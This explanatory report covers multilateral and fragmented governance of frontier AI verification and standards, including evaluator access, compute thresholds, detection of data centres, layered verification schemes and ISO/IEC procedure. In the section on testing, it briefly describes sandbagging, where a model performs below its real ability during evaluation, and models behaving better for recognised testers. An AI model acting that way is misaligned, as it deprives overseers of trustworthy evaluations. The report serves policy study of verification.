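# Multilateral versus fragmented governance of frontier AI verification and standards

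## What do verification and standard-setting for frontier AI involve, and who could do them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 were two examples in the autumn of 2026. A few companies, mostly in the United States or China, develop these models, and people in nearly every country use them. Governments worry that the models could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and that developers may cut corners on safety to keep up with competitors.

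Addressing that worry requires standard-setting, which means writing down what a developer must do or show, and verification, which means having someone other than the developer check the result. As of early December 2026, no institution does either job for the whole world.

A *standard* is an agreed written rule for what a developer must do, or an agreed written method for measuring some property of a model. An *evaluation* is a test, run by the developer or an outsider, of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Verification* is a check by someone other than the party concerned that a claim about an AI system is true or a commitment has been kept. Evaluation and verification are distinct, though people often confuse them. If a company tests its own model and publishes the score, it has evaluated the model, but nobody has verified the score. An inspector who confirms that the model on sale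 is the same one that a laboratory tested is doing verification, even without running any capability test. Auditing combines the two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, plus evaluation of their systems and practices against standards.

States also verify each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess one another's compliance. In its terms, the Prover is the state that tries to show its compliance, and the Verifier is the state that examines the evidence. Checks on companies and states are connected. If two governments agree that no developer will release an untested model, each has to trust how the other supervises its companies.

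### One safety claim, from wording to consequence

Suppose a developer says its model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon. Six things have to happen before that claim is any use to a foreign government.

Nobody can test the claim until a standard defines its terms. The claim doesn't specify whether the help goes to a novice or a trained virologist, or how much help counts as "serious". Evaluators often measure *uplift*, the assistance a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. If 10 novices in 100 complete a difficult laboratory exercise with a search engine, and 16 in 100 complete it with the model, the uplift is six percentage points. The standard must then specify whether that is serious, and whether the test applies to the model with its safety filters on or off.

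The developer itself, a government, the European Union, or an organisation such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could write that standard. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI at which one account placed standards late in a sequence: public debate, principles, regulation, standards that show how to implement the regulation, and finally assurance and certification. Foreign governments can hardly adopt a standard they cannot read. The White House, for example, finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

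Even a clear standard may not address the danger it was meant to prevent. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if a model is verified beyond doubt to score below a threshold, a separate analysis is needed to determine whether the threshold addresses the original concern.

Next, an evaluator needs access to the model. An evaluator who can use only the public product is testing the model and its filters together. Testing the model alone requires a version without the filters, and the evaluator needs it before release if the results are to affect the release. The developer usually decides whether to grant this access. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that leading companies have praised independent evaluation firms but can limit those firms' access or dispense with their evaluations. Outsiders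 also cannot easily rebuild a model to study it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

Someone must then run the test, and its author may be yet another party. In a recent example from chemistry, Scale AI, a private company, built a set of 600 questions called DualChem with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. (By October 2026 the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the answers could serve good or harmful ends. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran them on roughly 30 frontier models and found accuracy of about 50% in general and about 67%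 for the best. Models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. Scale withheld the questions so that developers' models could not learn them in training. These figures come from the company, and they measure answers on paper. Finding out how much a novice gains from such answers would take an experiment with people.

Someone must judge whether test results support a claim such as "this model cannot give dangerous help." This is difficult because a failed attempt to extract such help shows only that these testers did not succeed with the methods and time they had. Harack and colleagues list the burden of proving a negative among the difficulties of AI verification. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify directly. A careful evaluator may therefore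 report its findings and let the developer or a regulator decide whether the model passes.

Other jurisdictions then accept the verdict, reject it or ask for their own test. Under *mutual recognition*, one jurisdiction agrees in advance to treat another's test results or certificates as its own. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe named its building blocks as common taxonomies, benchmarks, and procedures for checking a product against a standard. Without these, one jurisdiction may be unable to use another's results. For example, a European regulator could not use a British finding about novices to answer a question about trained biologists.

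The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by researchers at Beijing institutions, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement, which the assessment treats as a single indicator. According to the report, the sample is not a ranking and does not support conclusions about other countries.

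The last step is responding if the model fails. The developer might add safeguards or postpone the release, a regulator with legal powers might forbid it, or nothing might happen. Baker and colleagues give an example of a rule that specifies the response. If tests show that a model widens access to weapons of mass destruction to an unmanageable degree, the developer must fix the problem, and show by further tests that it has done so, before large-scale deployment. Few governments seem ready to apply such a rule. In the World Internet Conference's assessment, only 5 of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for risk mitigation and control over deployment.

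In American car safety, a single agency does most of the work of setting and verifying standards. According to the Associated Press, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public and prescribes national standards. For a frontier model, by contrast, an ISO committee could write the standard, a company in California could grant access, a contractor could design the test, the British government could run it, and officials in Brussels could decide whether to believe the result and what to do about it.

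### Who could share the work

A *universal body*, such as the United Nations or one of its agencies, is open to all states. The usual model for verification is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military purposes. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods for lessons about AI. A universal body has the best claim to speak for countries that use frontier AI without building it, but it also needs the consent of the countries that do build it, which is a serious obstacle.

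A *regional body* has fewer members and can have much stronger powers over them. The European Union is the main example, because it can pass binding law and apply it to any company that sells in its market, wherever that company is based.

An *ad hoc coalition* is a group of states, sometimes joined by companies, that acts together on one matter without a founding treaty. It can form quickly, but its members can also leave quickly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links government testing bodies from several countries, is a technical version of such a coalition.

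Governance is fragmented when several such bodies make rules and check compliance with no one above them to decide which standard applies or oblige one body to accept another's findings. The lack of such an authority matters more than the number of bodies. *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft report that Tanner and colleagues discuss, sorts policy instruments by their level of abstraction and counts eight layers in 2020 and fifteen in 2025. Participants in the discussion worried about requirements that differ in terminology, definitions and scope, though they broadly agreed that the growth in layers was not in itself the problem. Some argued that reconciling these requirements falls hardest on small organisations and public-sector users. Participants also worried that harmonisation could weaken a common rule until everyone would sign it.

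Scholars of international relations call such an arrangement a *regime complex*, meaning a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject without a hierarchy among them. A single frontier model can fall under EU law, come up in a UN discussion and undergo a test based on methods that the Network's members developed together. The term is descriptive, and whether one central body would do better is disputed.

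### Why the place of development matters

Access, the second step in the chain, depends heavily on where the company is located. A government can order a company on its own territory to hand over a model or to keep it from foreigners. A foreign government can ask for access or threaten to close its market, but that threat is weak if the country is small.

The United States and China hold most of this power. Using a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, Stanford HAI attributes 50 notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI selects the models by hand and assigns them by their authors' affiliations, so some count twice, and "notable" is a wider category than "frontier". Computing power is similarly concentrated. According to The Next Web (2026), the preliminary report of the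 UN's scientific panel on AI puts the American share of the capacity behind the leading AI supercomputers at around three-quarters and the Chinese share at roughly 15%.

Some developers, however, publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, so anyone with the hardware and staff can test it without permission. Unrestricted publication of weights was the second most common form of release in Stanford HAI's count, after access through the developer's own servers. But this testing begins after release, when nobody can recall the copies.

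Public testing capacity is not concentrated where most frontier developers are. CAISI receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). One of the best-equipped public evaluators is therefore in a country with very few frontier developers, and it relies on foreign companies to give it access.

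### Degrees of withdrawal

Because of that dependence, a leading state can do damage without leaving any arrangement. A leading state is one whose developers, chips or market are large enough that an arrangement works differently without it. "Withdrawal" covers three kinds of conduct.

*Formal exit* ends a state's membership, normally through a procedure in the founding treaty, so the exit is documented and dated. A coalition without a treaty may have no such procedure.

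*Non-participation* is harder to see because the state formally remains a member but sends no experts, joins no tests or declines to sign what the others agree to.

*Denial of access, money or data* deprives the other members of what they need to work. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. UK AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1, though it is unclear whether the request was the reason. It did test GPT-6 Astra before release.

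Membership in the Network does not reliably show how much an institute cooperates. In February 2026, CAISI's parent institute announced points on which the Network had agreed about automated evaluations. By August, Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

The table shows the main bodies as of early December 2026.

| Body | Membership | Function | Power to compel |
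|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Independent experts | Assesses evidence on risks and benefits | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | Discussion among governments | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 states signed its founding agreement in July 2026 | Promotes beneficial, safe and fair AI | None among its reported purposes |
| ISO | National standards bodies | Writes technical standards | None, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
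| European Union | 27 states | Makes and applies binding AI law | Yes, within its market |
| The Network | Testing bodies from several countries | Joint tests and shared methods | None |
| UK AISI | United Kingdom | Tests frontier models | None; developers grant access voluntarily |
| CAISI | United States | Tests frontier models and develops test methods | None; developers take part voluntarily |

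## What can one country check about another country's AI?

A government can learn a little about a foreign model on its own, but it needs the developer's help to learn more. The checks that an agreement between rivals would depend on also require help from the state where the developer operates. The methods below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest.

### Published documents and incident reports

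Developers usually publish a safety document when they release a frontier model, with the results of their own tests and a description of the safeguards. A foreign government can read it to learn what the developer claims to have done, and then has a written statement to hold the developer to later.

Public documents are a weak check because the developer chooses what goes in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that public information rarely covers the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, found that recent releases came with less detailed documentation of training data, model limitations and benchmarks than earlier ones.

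One government can send another an incident report when something goes wrong, such as a model taking part in a cyberattack. The United States and China discussed an emergency mechanism for this in September 2026. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), it was not yet operating in mid-November, and warnings depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. The mechanism is meant to stop an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis, and it could be worth having for that alone. Incident reporting is weak as verification because the recipient learns only what the sender noticed and decided to pass on. If no report arrives, there may have been no incident, an incident may have gone undetected, or the other government may be hiding one.

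### Testing the model

Any government that can buy access to a model can test it through the same interface as other customers. It can submit questions and tasks to learn how the product behaves with its filters on. The developer doesn't have to grant any special access, but it can close the account.

Baker and colleagues list three things this kind of test misses. A state or company may use a model for hacking or internal research without ever offering it to the public. A dishonest developer may recognise the tester and make the model behave better for them, although recognising testers could be difficult. The test also reveals little about how a model came to behave as it does. If a model gives dangerous help, the tester cannot tell whether its safeguards were always poor or whether someone trained them away.

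With deeper access, the evaluator gets a version of the model without the filters, sometimes before release. Testing this version shows what the model could do for a user who bypassed the safeguards or a thief who stole the weights. Both the developer and its home government have to allow this access. The White House, for example, has asked for new models to be kept from UK AISI.

A government is better placed than foreign governments to check AI developed in its own country. The US government's CAISI reported about 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul (*Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*). The American authorities did not name the models, so another government could do little with the results.

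Even with full access, an evaluator can't be sure that test results show what the model in use can do. A model may perform below its real ability during a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Harack and colleagues count this among the open-ended problems of evaluation. The evaluator also has to trust that the developer goes on to use the same model that was tested.

### Inspecting how the developer works

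An inspection of procedures covers the company as well as the model. The company has to give inspectors access to its offices and files. They interview staff and examine training processes, the allocation of computing power and the records of safety decisions. They learn whether the company follows its safety policy, and they can look at models that it uses only internally.

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can assess mainly one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information and assesses the company as a whole. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception, which is roughly what a rival state would want. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. An audit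 at any level goes out of date, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

Chinese rules and a proposal for American companies differ on who may inspect AI developers, but neither gives a foreign government a right of entry. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, says Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of any company that offers a generative AI service to the public. Chinese rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory during development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed giving evaluators such a place in American companies, with checkpoints when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities, but this was not American law.

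### What an outsider can see of a data centre

Most proposals for checking agreements between states focus on hardware, because algorithms and data take up little space and are easy to copy. The specialised chips that train frontier models are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, and few companies can make them. A rule can therefore apply above a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

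Suppose that an agreement covers any training run of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and that a developer's chips each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. That is about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The run then needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. The developer could use 29,000 chips for 100 days, or half as many for 200.

An outside monitor would probably notice the building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), so this site would draw about 29 MW. They find that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, mainly because the cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. Below 10 MW, the cooling looks increasingly like that of ordinary commercial buildings. The 10 MW threshold rests on one open analysis, in which a classifier found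 every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities.

The monitor would find it harder to tell what the building was for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power at a steady rate. Even if the monitor knew that the site held 29,000 AI chips, it could work out only the most computation they could have done, which is 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days at full capacity. The chips might have been used to answer customers' questions rather than to train a model, or might have been idle half the time.

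Sales records can help locate another country's AI chips, but not all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The run in the example needs about 3% of that million, so the records cannot rule out a hidden site of this size. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule one out either if the owner is actively concealing it. They consider a hidden site of 100,000 chips difficult but still possible.

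*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide data centers underwater. Satellites can track ships and monitor shipyards, but a cable installed before the agreement began would not stand out. Acoustic detection is possible in principle but depends heavily on the local geography. The paper's more useful point is that a state would attract suspicion by refusing seabed monitoring. Baker and colleagues add that very few companies have experience building underwater, and their employees might talk.

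### Three ways round a compute threshold

*More efficient training* lowers the amount of computation that a given capability requires. If better algorithms cut it to a tenth, the developer in the example needs 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2,900 chips drawing about 3 MW. The run is then below both the threshold and the size that satellites reliably detect. Governments could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP so that the law covers the run again, but that would not make it any easier for satellites to detect. Baker and colleagues accept that states probably cannot stop any particular capability from eventually spreading. They say verification lets governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before others catch up.

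*Distributed runs* spread the work over several sites. The original run could be split among ten sites with 2,900 chips each. The rule would still apply because the total is unchanged, but no single site would stand out. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the developer loses minimal efficiency this way. The developer still has to obtain 29,000 chips and employ people at each site, so tracking chips from the factory and encouraging whistleblowers would work better here than satellite pictures.

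*Post-training* is further training after the main run, for example to make a model better at reasoning or at using software. Post-training that took 10²⁴ FLOP, 1% of the main run, would occupy about 290 chips for 100 days. It could add abilities that the model lacked when evaluators tested it. A developer that starts with weights someone else has published does not need a main run.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Four of them set thresholds, and these would treat the run in the example differently. Two would forbid it, with limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP on any training run. The other two would require a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP and forbid only runs above 10²⁷. One of these also caps the speed of a computing cluster at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, which 29,000 chips would slightly exceed. Only two of the four have a rule for post-training.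 One sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, and the other requires a licence for changes that increase a model's capabilities.

### Looking abroad through the supply of chips

The United States can get information about foreign data centres that most states cannot, because it controls exports of the chips inside them. A rule of 16 November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China and Russia to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences.

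Enforcing a rule still requires on-site inspection. When the US Commerce Department investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company it suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, its agents carried out on-site checks with Singapore's police. Although the American government had leverage, it relied on Singapore for the authority to enter.

Checks on companies that rent out computing power also have a gap, because several of the largest developers own their data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares these checks to financial regulation, which works because money passes through banks. A developer that uses its own data centre has no equivalent intermediary.

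### Six layers of verification

Researchers began to sort these methods systematically in 2024. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) distinguished methods that a state can use alone, such as satellites and financial intelligence, from those that need access to a site and those that need changes to hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technologies did not exist yet, but argued that physical inspection could often replace them. Verification would then depend less on new technology and more on whether states agree to admit inspectors.

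Baker and colleagues went into much more detail in 2025. Starting from a framework that nuclear inspectors use, they divide the task into four questions:

1. Did the developer do the work that it declared, in the way that it declared?
2. Did that work comply with the rules?
3. Did the known data centres do anything else on a large scale?
4. Are there large data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that nobody declared?

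A verification regime is about as strong as its weakest check, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, the state would hide a data centre and face a 20% chance of being caught. Koopmanschap and Barten expect checks on the fourth question to fail first as thresholds fall.

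Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each a set of similar methods that could answer all four questions if states built it fully. They leave out satellite images because these cannot fully answer any of the questions by themselves.

| Layer | What it would supply | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the models, code and data that each chip used | Early versions exist; their security is doubtful |
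| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Partly possible on existing hardware; the strongest version needs new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings | Needs research; leaves wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Usable soon; reliability unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Admissions and inconsistencies | Usable soon; reliability unclear |
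| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | In use already; hard for third parties to confirm |

As an example of the sensor layer, suppose the developer with 29,000 chips declares a run of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. To answer the first question, the Verifier picks random segments of the declared training and repeats them on chips it trusts to see whether the results are approximately the same. It can repeat only a small part of the training. If 1% of the segments were false, and every false segment failed when repeated, repeating 300 randomly chosen segments would expose at least one false segment with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In practice, a developer may be able to fake results that pass this test, so the Verifier needs further tests to guard against that.

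To answer the third question, the Verifier reads the power meters. The declared run should have taken about 70 days, so if the meters show 100 days at full load, the declaration doesn't account for 30 of them. The developer could reply that the run was inefficient, so the Verifier needs to know how fast that kind of work should run on those chips. Nobody has completely solved that problem. For the fourth question, the layer relies on tracking chips from the factory to the data centre and inspecting a random sample of them.

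Checks at the chip layer would be more precise, since the chips themselves would record what they ran. But the Verifier would have to trust chips that a rival may have designed, made and operated. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Engineers can avoid that expense by attaching taps and sensors to existing machines, but precise measurement might take one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices.

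Harack and colleagues have a similar view of the timing. They expect new features inside chips to take years, but think separate verification devices might need as little as several months of focused work.

The two reports differ more on how far to rely on personnel-based checks. Baker and colleagues think each personnel layer, in its full version, could verify an agreement on its own. They point out that hundreds of people work on a frontier model, citing the 287 contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4 and the 1,254 Google DeepMind listed for Gemini. Harack and colleagues consider personnel-based checks too unreliable to verify an agreement alone and would use them alongside technical ones. Their view seems safer for an agreement between rivals, because a state can restrict a secret project to a few carefully chosen people. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that automation may reduce the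 number of people a project needs.

### The secrecy problem

The evidence that would settle most of these questions is what developers most want to protect. A model's weights are a computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The training code and customers' data are sensitive too. The verifier must also keep its test questions secret, because a developer that knew them in advance could prepare for them. Either side may also suspect that a monitoring device is meant for espionage or sabotage.

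The usual proposal relies on a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The string does not reveal the file, but if someone later produces a file, anyone can check whether it is the one that the string came from. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that works roughly like this:

1. Equipment in the Prover's data centre calculates commitments for the models, code and data in use, and the Verifier receives only the commitments.
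2. The Prover later sends the real files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and both sides guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments and run the Verifier's secret tests on them.
4. Only the result comes out, for example "compliant" or "not compliant".

The commitments could come from new devices in the network equipment or from *confidential computing*, a feature of some existing AI chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. Confidential computing is the quicker option, but it has the security problems of the chips it runs on. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of confidential computing and related security features. The new devices would use mature technology, but Harack and colleagues say that their cost and difficulty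 at scale are unknown. Both options require the neutral data centre and continuous monitoring of the hardware on both sides.

A small part of this has worked in practice. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic showed how several parties could inspect code together and then run it on private data from each of them. Because the participants were cooperating, the demonstration is weak evidence of how well the method would withstand a hostile intelligence service.

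### Pilots and criticism in 2026

Work in 2026 has concentrated on network taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all data entering or leaving a computing cluster without either side trusting the other's processors. The fingerprints would give the verifier raw evidence of what declared machines did. The paper does not cover undeclared machines.

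*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines taps, random sampling and repeated computation in one design. The evidence it captures would identify each pass of data through a model, which machine ran it and when. A Verifier could then check, for example, that a data centre was running only approved models and was not training new ones.

Nobody seems to have tested a complete system of this kind. Naci Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that technical participants at a workshop were interested in building small demonstrations from off-the-shelf parts but had not yet settled on a plan. They also discussed ways around a conflict between verification and security. The strictest protections against theft require encrypting traffic inside a data centre, and a tap reveals little about traffic it cannot decrypt.

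In the most quoted estimate of readiness, Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They thought agreements to pool resources were already verifiable, as were agreements to share chips or knowledge if the sender could tolerate the risk of misuse. Because the five-year estimate depends on serious effort, states will not automatically be ready in 2030. If small demonstrations were still at the planning stage in 2026, most of the work remains.

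Harack and colleagues rated weapons lowest, with limited verifiability even after five years. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Harack and colleagues' assessment suggests there may be no good way to monitor it.

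*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a more basic criticism. Arms inspectors take physical measurements that trained experts on any side can compare with an objective standard. AI has no equivalent method for detecting a harmful outcome in advance. Research into the inner workings of neural networks may eventually provide one, but its results are not yet conclusive enough for experts to generally accept them.

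The criticism applies strongly to Baker and colleagues' second question when the rule is about safety, since two honest laboratories can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. It applies less to the other three questions, because chips, electricity and hours of operation are physical quantities that inspectors could count much as they count missiles. An agreement that limits computation is therefore easier to check than one that requires models to be safe, even though safety is what most governments care about.

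### Which checks need the host state's consent

A government needs no consent from the host state to read published documents, test a public product, download published weights, look at satellite images or gather intelligence. The host state can make some of this harder, for instance by keeping a product off foreign markets. These checks can show what a public model does and roughly where the large data centres are.

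A country needs the developer's permission to inspect a foreign company's procedures or test its AI without safeguards. The host state may never have formally agreed to these checks, but it can stop them. Incident reports between governments depend entirely on the host state, which writes them.

The remaining checks need the other country's active cooperation. Surveillance aircraft need permission to enter its airspace, and electricity records have to come from its utilities. Inspectors, network taps, sensors and staff interviews all require entry to sites on its territory, and a neutral data centre requires a joint project. Whistleblower programmes are a partial exception, because a foreign government can accept a report from anyone. They would be much more effective with regular private meetings with employees, but those need the host country's agreement. Export controls are another partial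 exception, because a supplier can demand information as a condition of sale. They give the United States some influence over data centres in Malaysia, but Malaysia gets no such influence over US data centres.

In the case of the 29,000 chips, a foreign government acting alone could probably detect a data centre of about 29 MW and guess at its purpose. It would need the host state to let someone in to find out whether the chips had trained a model, how much computation the training took and whether anyone had tested the model.

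## How are international technical standards made, and who has a vote?

An inspector with access to a laboratory or data centre also needs a written standard to check it against. The two main organisations that write international standards are ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The members of both are national standards bodies, not governments, and each country has one seat.

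ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, as EU law does with European standards. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) notes that World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions where a standard would not serve a country's legitimate aims. A vote in ISO can therefore affect the law of a country that took no part in the drafting.

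### From proposal to publication

Suppose a national body wants an international standard for measuring the uplift that a model gives novices in a laboratory. For each committee, a national body chooses whether to be a participating member, which has a duty to vote, or an observing member, which can comment. Under the joint directives of ISO/IEC (2026), the proposal then goes through six stages:

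1. *Proposal.* Participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five of them (four in a small committee) must nominate experts to do the work.
2. *Working draft.* The experts write a text in a working group until they agree on it.
3. *Committee draft.* National bodies comment for at least eight weeks. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. Consensus does not have to be unanimous, and an objector has no veto.
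4. *Enquiry.* All national bodies, including those outside the committee, have 12 weeks to vote on the draft.
5. *Approval.* After revisions, all national bodies vote on the final text for six weeks. The committee can skip this vote if the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes.
6. *Publication.* ISO and IEC publish the standard within six weeks.

To pass the enquiry and approval stages, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes to be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count.

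For example, suppose 40 participating members vote on the uplift standard, 27 for and 13 against. That is 67.5% in favour, which is just enough. Ten other national bodies also vote, eight for and two against. This brings the negative votes to 15 out of 50, or 30%, so the draft fails. If five of the participating members that voted against had abstained, the negative votes would have been 10 out of 45, or 22%, and the draft would have passed. No country can block a standard alone, and a country that dislikes a draft makes it easier to pass by abstaining instead of voting against it.

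The default periods for votes and comments add up to 38 weeks. Drafting and revision take up the rest of the usual total, which Roberts and Ziosi put at 18, 24 or 36 months. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though the committee can get one extension of up to a year. Work can also start well before a project formally begins. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the AI committee set up an advisory group on a management standard in October 2019, a year before it approved the project plan.

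The committee must review a new standard within five years, and can then confirm it for up to 12 more. It can start a revision earlier if the text goes out of date.

### The joint committee on AI

ISO and IEC write AI standards together in a subcommittee called JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in April 2018. Its parent committee for information technology, JTC 1, adds some procedures of its own to the general directives. SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating members, 16 observing members and 6 published standards. In 2025, Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating and 25 observing members. The most recent count of published standards is 45, from the retailer iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* in April 2026.

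Few of these standards deal specifically with frontier models. Some apply to any company that develops AI, and others cover older, narrower systems. The table lists the main examples.

| Document | Subject | Relevance to frontier models | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Applies to any developer | Published |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risks | Applies to any developer, in general terms | Published |
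| ISO/IEC 22989 | Concepts and terms | An amendment would cover generative AI | Published; amendment pending in May |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Reducing bias in systems that classify or predict | Doubtful for models that write text | Published |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Applying software-testing standards to AI | General guidance on planning tests | Published |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses | Direct | Early work in August |
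| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing AI systems that answer text with text | Direct | Early work in June |

No published SC 42 standard appears to specify how to measure help with a biological weapon, or how much help is too much. The two testing projects at the bottom of the table come closest. Singapore proposed the one on text systems, which covers benchmarks and red teaming, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). ISO's description of the project includes safety as part of the quality that testers would assess. Even if SC 42 finishes the document, the text may specify how to run and record a test but not what result a model must achieve.

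Access to the finished texts is also limited. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for the general testing specification, TS 42119-2. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that ISO and IEC earn royalties from their mostly paywalled standards, which makes them a poor fit for anyone who thinks safety standards should be a public good. SC 42 has supported a request to make its terminology standard free.

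### Why a government can leave while its companies stay

The US member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation. Companies, trade associations and government agencies help form its positions. ISO lists ANSI as the secretariat of SC 42 and an American, Wael William Diab, as the chair until the end of 2027. ANSI also runs the secretariat of JTC 1, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024).

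These posts give the United States no extra votes. The chair cannot vote, and both the chair and the secretariat have to set national interests aside. They still influence procedure, because the secretariat prepares drafts and handles comments, and the chair decides whether there is consensus.

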